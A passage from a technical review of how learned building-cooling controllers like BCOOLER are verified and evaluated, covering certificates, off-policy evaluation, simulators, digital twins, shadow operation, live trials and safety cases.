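The certificate also has a mathematical problem. The theorem requires every state to lie close to a recorded one. To measure the gaps, Ziadi and colleagues calculated the distance from each recorded state to its nearest recorded neighbour and took the largest as the radius. This does not guarantee that every state lies within that radius of a recorded one, although they say it does. Suppose the recorded temperatures are 22.0, 22.1, 24.0 and 24.1°C. Each is 0.1°C from its nearest neighbour, so the radius is 0.1°C, but a room at 23°C is 0.9°C from the nearest record.

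The second condition makes this worse. In a continuous run, each recorded next state is also the starting state for the following step, so if all the next temperatures lie between 21.0 and 25.0°C, the records contain almost nothing outside that range. A zone at 20.5°C is about half a degree from the nearest record, more than 40 times the reported gap of 0.0107°C. The researchers cannot tell from the data what the controller would do there, although the theorem is supposed to cover 20.5°C. To meet both conditions, they would have to start a great many separate runs near the edges of the band.

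Recording enough states to cover the band is not realistic either. With a gap of 0.0107°C, covering each zone's six-degree range takes about 280 recorded values, and covering all eight zones takes every combination of those values, about $4 \times 10^{19}$ states. A simulated year contains 52,560 states. Ziadi and colleagues do write that the certificate depends on the operating conditions that the data cover. Read that way, it covers only states almost identical to ones the policy has already visited, and nothing ensures that the building will stay in those states.

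The Lipschitz constants are uncertain too, apart from the policy network's. The researchers calculated an upper bound of 8.30 for that constant from the network's weights. Multiplying the bounds of the separate layers gives a much looser bound of 19.8. They estimated the other constants by finding pairs of records that differ mainly in one respect and taking the largest ratio of output change to input change. The largest ratio among observed pairs can't exceed the largest among all possible pairs, so even with perfect pairs the estimate is either too low or, at best, exact. For example, if a compressor shuts down at a certain outdoor temperature and no pair of records spans that temperature, the estimate does not reflect the resulting jump.

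Imperfect pairs can also make an estimate too high, though this is a less serious flaw than the gaps. A constant of 34.6 for zone temperatures would allow a 0.1°C difference between two rooms to grow to almost 3.5°C in ten minutes with everything else equal, which does not happen in real rooms. Other differences between the paired records probably inflated the ratio, so some of the constants may well be safe overestimates.

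For estimating the constants, the study cites *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022), which uses a more careful method. It draws pairs of states at random from the whole permitted range, records the largest ratio in each of many batches, and fits a statistical distribution to these maxima. The estimate is the upper end of that distribution, which can lie above every observed ratio. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) goes further by testing whether the maxima fit the assumed distribution and then raising the estimate until it exceeds the true constant with a chosen probability. Both methods need samples from everywhere the system might go, which records from one policy's normal operation do not provide.

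Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* that if a plan passes through a region without data, two systems can match every record and yet behave arbitrarily differently there. A sound method must then refuse to certify the plan or give bounds too wide to be useful, unless another source provides a limit on how fast the system's behaviour can change. The data can show that such a limit is wrong, but they can't confirm that it holds between the recorded points.

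They also tested their own method on a simulated vehicle with a Lipschitz constant that was too small by a factor of about 32. The recorded data did not contradict this constant, so the method issued a certificate, and the vehicle hit the obstacle. Even after they halved the constant again, the data exposed the error in only 9 of 140 conditions.

More data of the same kind can even do harm. One of the methods compared fits a single error bound to all the records. For plans outside the recorded region, its predicted range contained the vehicle's true path 42 percent of the time with 25 records and under 5 percent with 400. The extra records all came from the recorded region, so the range became narrower without becoming more accurate elsewhere. A building team that adds data from another mild summer to its logs runs the same risk when a heatwave arrives. By contrast, for action sequences from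 a learned policy, collecting the same number of records along the planned routes raised the share of safe plans that got a certificate from 70 to 97 percent.

Huang and colleagues suggest deriving the limit from physical equations with known ranges for their parameters. This is feasible for a room, where heat loss depends on the walls, windows and ventilation. It is harder for a chiller plant, where machines start, stop and activate automatic protections.

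### Errors in what the controller measures

The proofs so far assume that the controller knows the true state. If the room's thermometer reads $e$ degrees too high, the controller heats the room by $0.3e$ degrees too little. The coldest possible next temperature was 20.7°C, which is 0.7°C above the band's lower limit, so the band remains invariant for errors of up to $0.7/0.3$, or about 2.3°C. That would cover the 2°F (1.1°C) error that BCOOLER's developers found in a chiller's thermometer.

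Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) extend this idea to more complicated systems in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They calculate a safety value for every state on a grid. This value is the smallest margin from failure that the system will reach from that state if all measurement errors and disturbances are as bad as possible. States with a value of zero or less are unsafe. They compute this value function from a known model of the system rather than training it.

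One test involved a taxiing aircraft that estimates its position on the runway from camera images. The researchers set error limits wide enough to contain a given share of the errors on test images. They could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if its errors stay within limits that contain 99.68 percent of the test errors. When they widened the limits to contain 99.7 percent, the proof failed, and the calculation produced a sequence of errors that would take the aircraft off the runway. A very small change in an assumption can reverse the result. Changing two settings of the steering controller restored the proof at 99.7 percent.

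In another test, a simulated rover drove around obstacles in the dark. The researchers simulated 10,000 random error sequences from each state on the grid, but these missed many of the states that the grid calculation had identified as unsafe, because random errors tend to cancel out, whereas in the worst case they all push in the same direction. A verification tool that propagates sets of states also gave sound results, but the region it marked as unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the grid calculation's, and the excess grew with the time horizon. The tests used grids with three or four dimensions and about 100 points in each, but a grid for BCOOLER's 50 sensor readings would be impossibly large.

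Checking the range of possible actions takes less computation, but it leaves out most of the control loop. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, trained a robot to avoid obstacles. For each state along its recorded routes, they calculated guaranteed limits on the actions the policy could choose if every input were off by up to 0.01. They then simulated nine actions from this range over a single control interval. Their safety rate is the share of states in which none of the nine actions leads to a collision.

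| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety rate, all states | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Safety rate, runs that ended in a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

Collisions were almost five times as common on the real robot, but the overall safety rate hardly changed. Even in runs that ended in a collision, more than nine-tenths of the states passed the check, because a robot heading for a wall passes until the last moment. He et al. state that only the limits on the actions are formally guaranteed, and that the check does not prove closed-loop safety. The safety rate is more useful for comparing policies. In their tests, the policy with the lowest average safety cost had a lower safety rate than theirs, at 97.4 percent, and slightly more collisions.

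### Limiting what the value function can choose

A closed-loop proof for a controller like BCOOLER has to cover a search over ten networks as well as the plant. One way to avoid analyzing the search is to prove which actions are safe and restrict the value function to those. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses this approach for networks that prevent vertical aircraft collisions. It starts from a proof that the system stays safe indefinitely if every action stays within a certain envelope. A verifier then only has to check that the network's actions stay within that envelope, and the first proof extends this single-decision check to every later step.

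The room shows how this works. Let $q$ be the number of degrees that the heating adds in one step, so that $T_{t+1} = 0.9\,T_t + 0.1\,w_t + q_t$. For outdoor temperatures from 0 to 10°C, the next temperature stays between 20 and 26°C whenever

$$20 - 0.9\,T_t \;\le\; q_t \;\le\; 25 - 0.9\,T_t$$

In a room at 20°C, the heating must add between 2 and 7 degrees. In a room at 26°C, it may add at most 1.6. A search-based controller can enforce this rule the way BCOOLER enforces its 59 limits on actions, by never generating a candidate that breaks it. The value function can then be completely wrong about energy without making the room too cold, and daily retraining does not invalidate the proof.

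The heating also has to be strong enough. If it can add only 1.5 degrees per step, a room at 20°C has no permitted action when it is freezing outside, and the proof fails for every possible controller. For a whole chiller plant, finding the envelope is the difficult part because it requires a model with reliable limits on how quickly the water warms when a chiller stops and how long the next one takes to start. BCOOLER's developers had no accurate simulator of their plants, so they would have had to get those limits from the manufacturers or from trials on the equipment.

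## Estimating live performance from logs, simulators and trials

A controller restricted to provably safe actions can still waste energy, and many plants lack the reliable model needed to prove safety. Engineers therefore have to estimate how much electricity a new controller would use and how often the water would get too warm. The easiest evidence to get is the plant's existing log, and using it puts nobody at risk.

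### Bellman error

The true value of an action equals the next reward plus the discounted value of what the policy does afterwards. The Bellman error is the amount by which a value function violates this equation:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\,Q(s', \pi(s'))\big]$$

Engineers can calculate the Bellman error, at least approximately, for every recorded step without knowing any true value. If it is zero for every action in every state, the value function is exactly right. But a log never contains every action in every state, and *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the missing ones matter.

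In their simplest example, there are two states and every reward is zero, so every true value is also zero. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.98$ and the log contains only the step from the first state to the second. A network that predicts 98 for the first state and 100 for the second has a Bellman error of $98 - (0 + 0.98 \times 100) = 0$ on this log, yet its first prediction is wrong by 98. The error in the first state is cancelled by the error in the second, which the log doesn't cover.

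Errors can cancel even when the log is complete. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the network's value and the true value, then

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a network that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 1. A network whose errors are randomly +1 or −1 also has an average Bellman error of 1, although its values are a hundred times closer to the truth. (The first network would still rank actions correctly.)

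Fujimoto and colleagues found the same thing in five simulated robots. They recorded logs with noisy versions of a trained policy, then estimated the value of the policy without the noise. One method minimised the Bellman error directly. The other was fitted Q evaluation, described below. The table gives the results for the noisiest logs, with the value error as a share of the average true value:

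| Robot | Bellman error, direct method | Bellman error, fitted Q | Value error, direct method | Value error, fitted Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 144 | 50% | 25% |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 170 | 63% | 22% |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 35 | 43% | 21% |
| Ant | 0.35 | 343 | 56% | 30% |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 484 | 63% | 10% |

The method with the far lower Bellman error was always less accurate. But among networks trained by the same method and tested on the policy's own data, a lower Bellman error usually went with a lower value error. An engineer can't rely on Bellman error to choose between two training methods, or when working from the old controller's log.

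### Reweighting the log

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data recorded under a different one. Importance sampling does this by giving more weight to records in which the old controller happened to act as the new one would. Suppose the old controller chose a high water flow at random 20 percent of the time, and the new one always chooses it. Each recorded decision with a high flow then counts five times and the others count zero. Over a series of decisions the weights multiply:

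$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i$$

Here $G_i$ is the return of recorded trajectory $i$. The estimate needs no model of the plant, and it is right on average if the old controller had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

The multiplication makes the method impractical for long sequences. If the old controller chose the new policy's action with probability 0.5 at each of 20 steps, only about one trajectory in a million matches, and a matching trajectory has a weight of $2^{20}$, or about one million. At five minutes per step, each trajectory lasts 100 minutes, and a year contains about 5,300 of them. The chance that any of them matches is about 0.5 percent. In most years the estimate would be zero, and in a year with a match it would be about 200 times too high.

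*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids multiplying probability ratios across time steps by reweighting single steps according to how often each policy would visit each combination of state and action. Those frequencies are hard to estimate because they depend on the plant's unknown dynamics. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines these weights with a learned value function to reduce the bias caused by estimation errors.

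Importance sampling, which reweights logged trajectories to estimate a new policy's performance, works poorly when the log comes from a deterministic rule-based controller. Such a controller takes one action with probability 1 in each situation, so a trajectory gets no weight if the new policy would have acted differently at any step. If every trajectory gets no weight, the estimate is zero kilowatt-hours. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that the data contain no information about rewards in regions the log doesn't cover. Analysts can drop those regions, but the estimate then applies to a different policy or a different set of conditions.

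Researchers who work on recommendations and rankings have found ways around this. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators fail drastically when the logging policy is deterministic, and uses the randomness of users' clicks instead. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) borrows logs from other domains. The first method needs user clicks, which a chiller plant doesn't have. But a company with many buildings could borrow logs from those whose controllers follow different rules, though it would have to assume that the machines in those buildings respond alike.

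A common warning sign is a low effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which is close to 1 when a single record dominates. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) uses it to rank estimates by risk before anyone knows the true result. It has a blind spot, however. Consider a single decision for which the old controller always ran two pumps, while the new one runs two half the time and three the other half. Every record then has a weight of 0.5, so the effective sample size equals the full number of records, although nothing in the log shows what happens with three pumps. The average weight reveals the gap, because it should be close to 1 and here it is 0.5.

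The alternative is to make the old controller act at random some of the time. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that when nobody knows which policy will be evaluated, choosing uniformly among all actions protects best against the worst case. But this also means taking undesirable actions, and the estimates can still be very inaccurate. BCOOLER explored more cautiously, drawing about one decision in twenty at random from the candidates that passed its checks. If 10,000 candidates pass and all are equally likely, each has a one in 200,000 chance of being chosen this way. If a new network would choose the same candidate, that single decision gets a weight of 200,000.

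### Fitting a value function or a model

Fitted Q evaluation avoids these weights by training a new value function for the policy under test:

1. For each recorded step, it finds the action that the new policy would take in the next state.
2. It multiplies the current network's prediction for that state and action by $\gamma$ and adds the recorded reward.
3. It trains the network to predict this total from the recorded state and action, then returns to step 2 with the updated network.

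Finally, the engineers average the network's values for the new policy's actions over typical starting states. For a controller like BCOOLER, step 1 requires a full search for each record, or about 10,000 searches for a month of data.

Step 2 uses predictions for actions that the log may not contain. Fitted Q evaluation did fairly well for the simulated robots partly because their logs contained a lot of random variation around the new policy's actions. In the earlier pump example, three formulas for power fitted the log equally well. Fitted Q evaluation might learn any of them, and the estimated power bill would depend on which one it learned.

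A third approach is to fit a model of the plant to the log and run the new policy in the model. Engineers can build some physics into the model, which helps where data are missing. But the model introduces a bias that more data of the same kind may not remove, as in Huang and colleagues' tests with a simulated vehicle.

### Off-policy evaluation in building control

In *Towards Off-policy Evaluation as a Prerequisite for Real-world Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2020) chose the model-based approach because ordinary building controllers are deterministic. They tested it on a simulated 600-square-metre space at Carnegie Mellon University, where the controller sets the temperature of the heating water. The "historical" log was also simulated and covered January to March under the existing controller.

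Researchers fitted a simple linear model that predicts the next room temperature from the last 12 temperatures, the water temperature and the weather. Its typical error was 0.14°C on weather from a different year. They then used the model to evaluate ten new policies and compared the estimates with results from the full simulator. On average, the estimates were off by 1.84 percent for energy and 14.1 percent for comfort. The errors were mostly overestimates, so they hardly affected the ranking of the policies, and an engineer using the estimates would have picked the right policy.

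This was close to the easiest possible case. The ten policies came from ten stages of training one network to imitate the existing controller, so their actions were similar to those in the log. The energy cost was the temperature of the supply water, which the policy itself chooses, so it was easy for the model to predict. Comfort depends on how the room responds, and the error in estimating it was almost eight times as large.

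Chen and colleagues also tried to estimate a margin of error. They drew 100 random resamples of the log, fitted a model to each, and used the spread of the estimates to form a 95 percent interval. For the policy they examined in detail, the interval contained the true energy cost but not the true comfort cost. Like BCOOLER's ensemble, resampling cannot reveal errors that come from the form of the model or from states missing from the log, because every fitted model shares them.

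If a model overstates costs by 14 percent, an engineer who compares the new policy's estimated cost with the old controller's measured cost will reject a policy that is 10 percent better. Running both controllers in the model is safer because at least part of the error cancels.

There is little other evidence from buildings. In *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained controllers entirely from logs, and these used up to 12.1 percent less power than a baseline. They measured the savings in a simulator, which a team with only a log can't do. Their logs came from controllers with deliberately added random noise, and they found that training required some suboptimal actions in the data. The log of a well-tuned building under a fixed rule has few such actions.

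### Training and testing in an imperfect simulator

A physics-based simulator can predict the effect of a setting the plant has never used. It can also return to the same state repeatedly, and Shioda and colleagues used this to check their critic's rankings. Its errors come from wrong assumptions about the building, and it helps to know how large the errors can be before they matter.

*How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (Building Energy Research Laboratory, 2025) describes a test at Columbia University. Matthew Kerr and Bianca Howard built four simulation models of one test house, varying the insulation and air leakage so their heat-loss coefficients were roughly 30 percent apart. They trained a controller on each model with deep Q-learning, in which a network learns the action values, then ran all four controllers in the real house. The controllers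 had learned different strategies, but each kept the temperature within 1°C of the setpoint both in simulation and in the house.

The result is valuable because the controllers ran in a real building, and it shows that temperature control can still work with a 30 percent error in heat loss. But it comes from only one house, so we can't tell how often an error that large would spoil control. A house with one heating task is also much simpler than a plant with several chillers.

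Keeping a temperature steady is also a forgiving task, because the controller reads the thermometer and corrects its own mistakes. In the single-room example from the previous section, the heater adds $8.7 - 0.3T$ degrees per step. When it is 5°C outside and the room loses a tenth of the temperature difference per step, the room settles at 23.0°C and the heater adds 1.8 degrees per step. If the real heat loss is 30 percent higher, the room settles at 21.7°C, which is still comfortable, but the heater adds 2.2 degrees per step, 21 percent more. A simulator can therefore be good enough to train a temperature controller and still give a poor estimate of its energy use. The researchers caution that accuracy may matter more for shifting energy use to cheaper hours, which depends on how much heat the house stores. The real house stored more than the models assumed.

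A controller's measured gain depends as much on the baseline as on the simulator. In *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues trained two controllers on two simulated weeks in July and tested them on two-week periods from August to November. Both beat the building's standard schedule in every test. The researchers then replaced one controller's decisions with their weekly averages, so that each setting changed only once in two weeks, and this still beat the schedule. They conclude that the schedule was inefficient. A better schedule may therefore provide most of an apparent gain from learning. The researchers calibrated the simulator with historical data and call a trial in a real building the critical next step.

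### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulator of one plant that engineers keep matched to that plant's sensor data. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built one for a data centre's cooling system. After calibration, the twin's average error against historical measurements was 1.86 percent for the power of the whole cooling plant, 1.11 percent for the chillers and 2.89 percent for the chilled-water pumps.

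They trained many controllers in the twin, discarded those that performed badly or broke the temperature and humidity limits, and kept the best. In the twin, this controller used 4.09 percent less energy than a conventional rule-based strategy. The abstract mentions validation on a real data centre's cooling system, but nobody measured the saving there.

There are two reasons to expect a smaller saving in reality. First, the team used the same twin to train the controllers, choose the best one and calculate its saving, so that controller may have won partly because of errors in the twin. Second, the best controller chose colder chilled water, which increased the chillers' power but reduced the pumps'. Controlling the water temperature as well as the air raised the saving from 3.08 to 4.09 percent, and this increase depends on the twin modelling both effects correctly at settings that the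 historical controller rarely used.

The plan for live use in Zhang and colleagues' framework is more cautious. The twin would simulate each proposed action before it reaches the plant, replace any unsafe action with the nearest safe setting, and show the result to an operator, who could reject it. This protects the plant only against failures that the twin can predict.

Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, replayed a year of logs from Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They trained a model to predict the power of the cooling and other supporting equipment, and treated any power above the prediction as waste, which came to about 85 megawatt-hours for the year. They then calculated the effect, at each ten-minute step, of hypothetically making the cooling water up to 1.5°C warmer or reducing its flow by up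 to 10 percent. According to the model, these changes could have recovered up to 96 percent of the waste.

Both figures may be too high. The method counts power above the prediction but ignores power below it, so random prediction errors alone would look like waste. The model's average error on test data was 0.026 megawatts. If errors above and below the prediction cancel out, half of that error lies above it, which adds up to about 108 megawatt-hours over the 49,869 records. The reported 85 could therefore consist entirely of ordinary prediction error. The replay also keeps the temperature of the returning water fixed when it reduces the flow, so the simulated water carries away less heat even though the computers produce as much as before. A safeguard limits this shortfall, but the model still predicts lower power partly because there is less heat to remove. Jadhav and Liu changed nothing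 on the live plant, and a short trial of the suggested settings would be the obvious check.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the learned controller reads the live sensors and computes an action at every step. The computer only logs this action, and the existing controller keeps running the plant.

*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) describes controllers trained on a digital twin of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system. In the twin, the best controller kept the servers within the desired temperature range 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.9 percent for a rule-based controller, and the cooling towers used 13 percent less power. All the results so far come from simulation. In future work, Naug and colleagues plan to use a small physical cooling rig, then shadow operation in a real data centre, and finally supervised control of a non-critical part of the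 plant.

Shadow operation is a good test of the system around the value function. It shows whether the controller finishes its search in time, handles a missing sensor, and proposes settings that the building management system would accept. Engineers can also examine the steps where the two controllers disagree most. Luo and colleagues regularly made such comparisons during BCOOLER's live use and found that it sometimes rejected good actions because its limits were too strict.

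A shadow log doesn't show what the proposed actions would have done. Suppose the learned controller proposes supply water at 47°F while the existing one keeps it at 44°F. The log then shows how the building behaved at 44°F, and five minutes later the learned controller again starts from a plant at 44°F. It is never tested in the conditions its own actions would have created. A controller that would slowly let a building overheat could therefore look sensible for months in shadow operation.

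### BCOOLER's live trials

Only controlling the real plant removes this gap, and few teams have done it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms.

At each of the two sites, BCOOLER and the rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months. Both therefore ran in similar weather, and because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week once every two weeks. The team discarded data from the two hours after each handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller's settings.

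Alternation alone doesn't make the conditions equal, so the team also sorted the hours by outdoor temperature and building load and compared the controllers only within the same group. It then averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group. Some invented figures show why this matters:

| Conditions | BCOOLER | Rule-based controller | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, low load | 300 hours at 180 kW | 500 hours at 200 kW | 10% |
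| Hot, high load | 500 hours at 475 kW | 300 hours at 500 kW | 5% |
| All hours | 364 kW | 313 kW | −17% |

BCOOLER is better in both conditions but looks 17 percent worse overall because it ran on more of the hot hours. Weighting the two savings by time gives an average of 7.5 percent, but hot hours use more power and so count for more in the electricity bill. If each controller had run for all 1,600 hours, BCOOLER would have used 6.4 percent less energy.

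Measured this way, BCOOLER saved about 9 percent of energy at one site and 13 percent at the other. It kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. The comparison was fairly demanding because the team had tuned the rule-based controllers before the trials. The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because a plant near full capacity leaves the controller fewer options.

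The savings also grew during the trial. More data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather could each explain this, and the trial can't separate their effects. Because the network changed every day, the figures are good evidence that the method as a whole saved energy at these two sites, but weaker evidence about any single version of the network.

Two features of the design could bias the result. A building's walls and furniture store heat for longer than two hours, so if one controller leaves the rooms slightly warmer in the evening, the other has to remove that heat the next day. A controller can also lower the measured load by delivering too little cooling for an hour, which moves that hour to a group with lower power use. The team's limits on water temperature make a large effect of this kind unlikely.

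Three months in a transitional season leave out much of the year, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

### How much a trial without failures can establish

A trial is much better at measuring average energy use than at ruling out rare failures. In three months of alternation, each controller runs for about 45 days. Suppose that none of those days has a serious failure, such as a loss of cooling. If the true chance of a failure is $p$ per day and the days are independent, the chance of $n$ days without one is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

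$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 45 days this gives 6.4 percent, or about one failure every 16 days. The real rate may be far lower, but the trial can't show it. The bound falls slowly as the trial gets longer:

| Days without a failure | Highest compatible daily failure rate |
|---|---|
| 45 | 6.4% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 365 | 0.8% |
| 2,995 (about eight years) | 0.1% |

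Even 0.1 percent per day is a failure every three years or so, which a hospital might find unacceptable.

The days are probably not independent, because hot days come in spells and a controller that copes with the first day of a spell will probably cope with the second. If the 45 days contain only nine separate spells of weather, the same formula gives an upper limit of 28 percent on the share of spells with a failure. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, but daily retraining or later changes to the building could alter it. The result applies only to days like those in the trial. For example, if no chiller broke down in a heatwave during the trial, the 45 days without a failure are no evidence that the controller can handle such a breakdown.

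## Incomplete requirements, changing buildings and the decision to go live

A trial without violations shows only that the plant stayed within the written limits. A proof or unit test also covers only the requirements someone thought to write down. BCOOLER had 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings, and compiling them was slow and error-prone.

### Writing down what a building manager knows

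Facility managers can say whether something is wrong in a particular situation. Luo and colleagues found it much harder to get a complete list of limits in advance, because the managers had never needed to state their limits so exactly. The team, Trane and the managers wrote the list specifically for BCOOLER.

Some limits were complicated. One had the form

$$t_1 \le \min\Big(h_3,\; 3 + \max\big(h_1,\; \min\big(l_1,\; l_1 + \tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}(o_1-l_2)\big)\big)\Big)$$

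where $t_1$ is a measured temperature and the other letters are either sensor readings or values chosen by the manager. It looks like a common type of rule that allows warmer water in mild weather. Suppose $o_1$ is the outdoor temperature and the manager enters $l_1 = 48$, $h_1 = 42$, $l_2 = 60$, $h_2 = 80$ and $h_3 = 50$, all in °F. The limit is then 50°F when it is 60°F outside, 48°F at 70°F and 45°F at 80°F. If someone enters $l_1$ and $h_1$ the wrong way round, the limit becomes 50°F in all weather. On a hot day the controller may then deliver water 5°F warmer than the manager intended, and a proof that it respects the mistyped limit would still succeed. The team did find sensors whose units differed from those of the constants in the limits.

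Limits can also contradict each other, even if each one is sensible. Suppose every running chiller needs at least 1,500 gallons of condenser water per minute, each pump can carry at most 1,400, and the plant may not run more pumps than chillers. Two chillers then need 3,000 gallons per minute, but two pumps carry only 2,800. The plant also falls short with one chiller or three. Conflicts at BCOOLER's sites sometimes left the search with no permitted action, and the team had to work out which limits were responsible. Other limits were too strict. The rule-based controller sometimes took actions that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its limits had allowed them. Some limits on sensor readings were so tight that both controllers broke them.

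Before going live, engineers can find many conflicts among the action limits by running the program that generates candidate actions on every state in the logs and counting the states for which it produces none. For the limits on sensor readings, they need to repeat the count with each new network, because checking those limits depends on the network's predictions.

A missing limit is harder to find than one that is too strict, which leaves the controller without options or makes it visibly worse than the old controller. A missing limit has no effect until the controller does something nobody wanted. A controller searching for low energy use is also likely to find the gap, because the action that uses the least energy often lies at the edge of what the limits allow. BCOOLER, for example, sometimes raised the supply water to its 45°F limit. If the rule-based controller had always kept the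 water at 42°F, nobody would have found any hint in years of logs that such a limit was needed.

To look for missing limits, engineers can ask managers about specific cases, since managers answer such questions well. For each sensor, engineers can note the range in which the old controller kept the reading, then show the manager cases in which the new controller would let the reading leave that range. A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is more systematic. A team goes through the system and asks what would happen if there were more of each quantity, less of it or none.

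The controller can't handle some requirements. The chillers had to share the running hours in certain proportions over several weeks, and their starting order could change only every few weeks. A network that predicts 15 minutes ahead can't be used to plan weeks ahead, so the team kept the starting order out of BCOOLER's control.

### When the building or the network changes

Even a complete list of requirements describes the plant at only one point in time. Luo and colleagues describe how chillers lose capacity and efficiency over months or years as minerals, biofilm, dirt and corrosion build up on their heat exchangers, and how cleaning restores the efficiency at once. Temperature sensors drift slowly, then jump when a technician recalibrates them. The software that passes BCOOLER's actions to the equipment also changed several times during the live experiment.

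Recalibrating a sensor can turn something the network learned correctly into an error. BCOOLER had learned to choose a setpoint of 47°F for the chiller whose thermometer read 2°F too high. Once a technician corrects the thermometer, the same setpoint delivers water at 47°F, which is 2°F over the limit.

Daily retraining corrects this more slowly than one might expect, because BCOOLER's network learned from all the data collected so far. Suppose it has 45 days of data with the 2°F error and $n$ days without it, and can't tell the two periods apart. If it learns the average, it will assume an error of

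$$2 \times \frac{45}{45+n}\ \text{°F}$$

This is still 1.7°F after a week and takes 135 days to fall to 0.5°F. A network that can compare the chiller's thermometer with the main one may adapt much faster. Otherwise the team has to correct the old readings or discard them, and discarding them leaves little training data.

The checks age in different ways, depending on whether the network or the building has changed:

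| Check | New network, same building | Same network, changed building |
|---|---|---|
| Model unit tests | Rerun automatically | Work out the expected effects again, then rerun |
| Proofs about single decisions | Rerun automatically; some may run out of time | Still true of the network, but the property may need new numbers |
| Extracted decision tree | Fit and check a new tree | The checks on its actions still hold, but it may perform worse |
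| Closed-loop proof | Rerun, or keep it if it covers every permitted action | Confirm that the plant still meets the proof's assumptions |
| Estimates from logs or a simulator | Recalculate automatically | Collect new data or recalibrate first |
| Live trial | Too slow to repeat every day | Repeat at least part of it |
| Review of the limits | Repeat if the controller starts to behave in new ways | Repeat with the manager |

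A computer can do most of the work in the middle column overnight, and BCOOLER's team used its aggregate unit-test score this way to decide on new versions. The work in the right-hand column mostly needs people, and somebody first has to tell them that the building has changed. A maintenance crew that cleans a heat exchanger may not know that some software tests depend on the exchanger's condition. The simplest remedy is a rule that certain jobs, such as recalibrating a sensor or replacing a pump, switch the plant back to the rule-based controller until the team has repeated the affected checks.

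Frequent retraining also makes it more likely that a faulty network will pass the automatic checks. Suppose the checks miss a serious fault in one new network out of 1,000. A team that releases a network every day then has a 31 percent chance of releasing at least one faulty network in a year, compared with 1.2 percent for a team that releases one a month. The expected number of faulty days is the same for both teams, because the monthly team's faulty network would stay in control for a month. But the monthly team has time for checks that don't fit into a daily schedule, such as a week of shadow operation or a review by an engineer. The drawback is that its network adapts more slowly to changes in the plant.

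### AMLAS-RL

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a method for developing one. It adapts an earlier method, AMLAS, which was designed for networks that learn from labelled examples. The paper's example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal with a limited energy supply, spend little time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle.

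The method has six stages, and each produces part of the argument:

1. **Safety scoping.** The team describes the system and its surroundings, studies the hazards and decides which safety requirements the learned component must meet. The vehicle has to reach its goal in at least 60 percent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10 percent of missions.
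2. **Safety requirements.** The team translates these into terms that engineers can build and test. Single actions are hard to label safe or unsafe, so the requirements usually concern whole sequences of actions. The vehicle's requirements needed no translation.
3. **Data management.** A reinforcement learning agent generates its own data, so this stage produces plans instead of datasets. There is a training plan, a test plan for the developers, and a verification plan that a separate team writes and the developers don't see. Any simulator has to match the real system and cover the conditions it will meet.
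4. **Model learning.** The developers design the reward, train one or more candidates, record their design choices and pick the best candidate using their own tests.
5. **Verification.** The separate team carries out its plan, concentrating on situations that could be unsafe.
6. **Deployment.** The team integrates the component into the full system, runs realistic scenarios and logs any faulty behaviour along with the sequence of states that led to it.

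If a stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one. The vehicle failed at stage 5:

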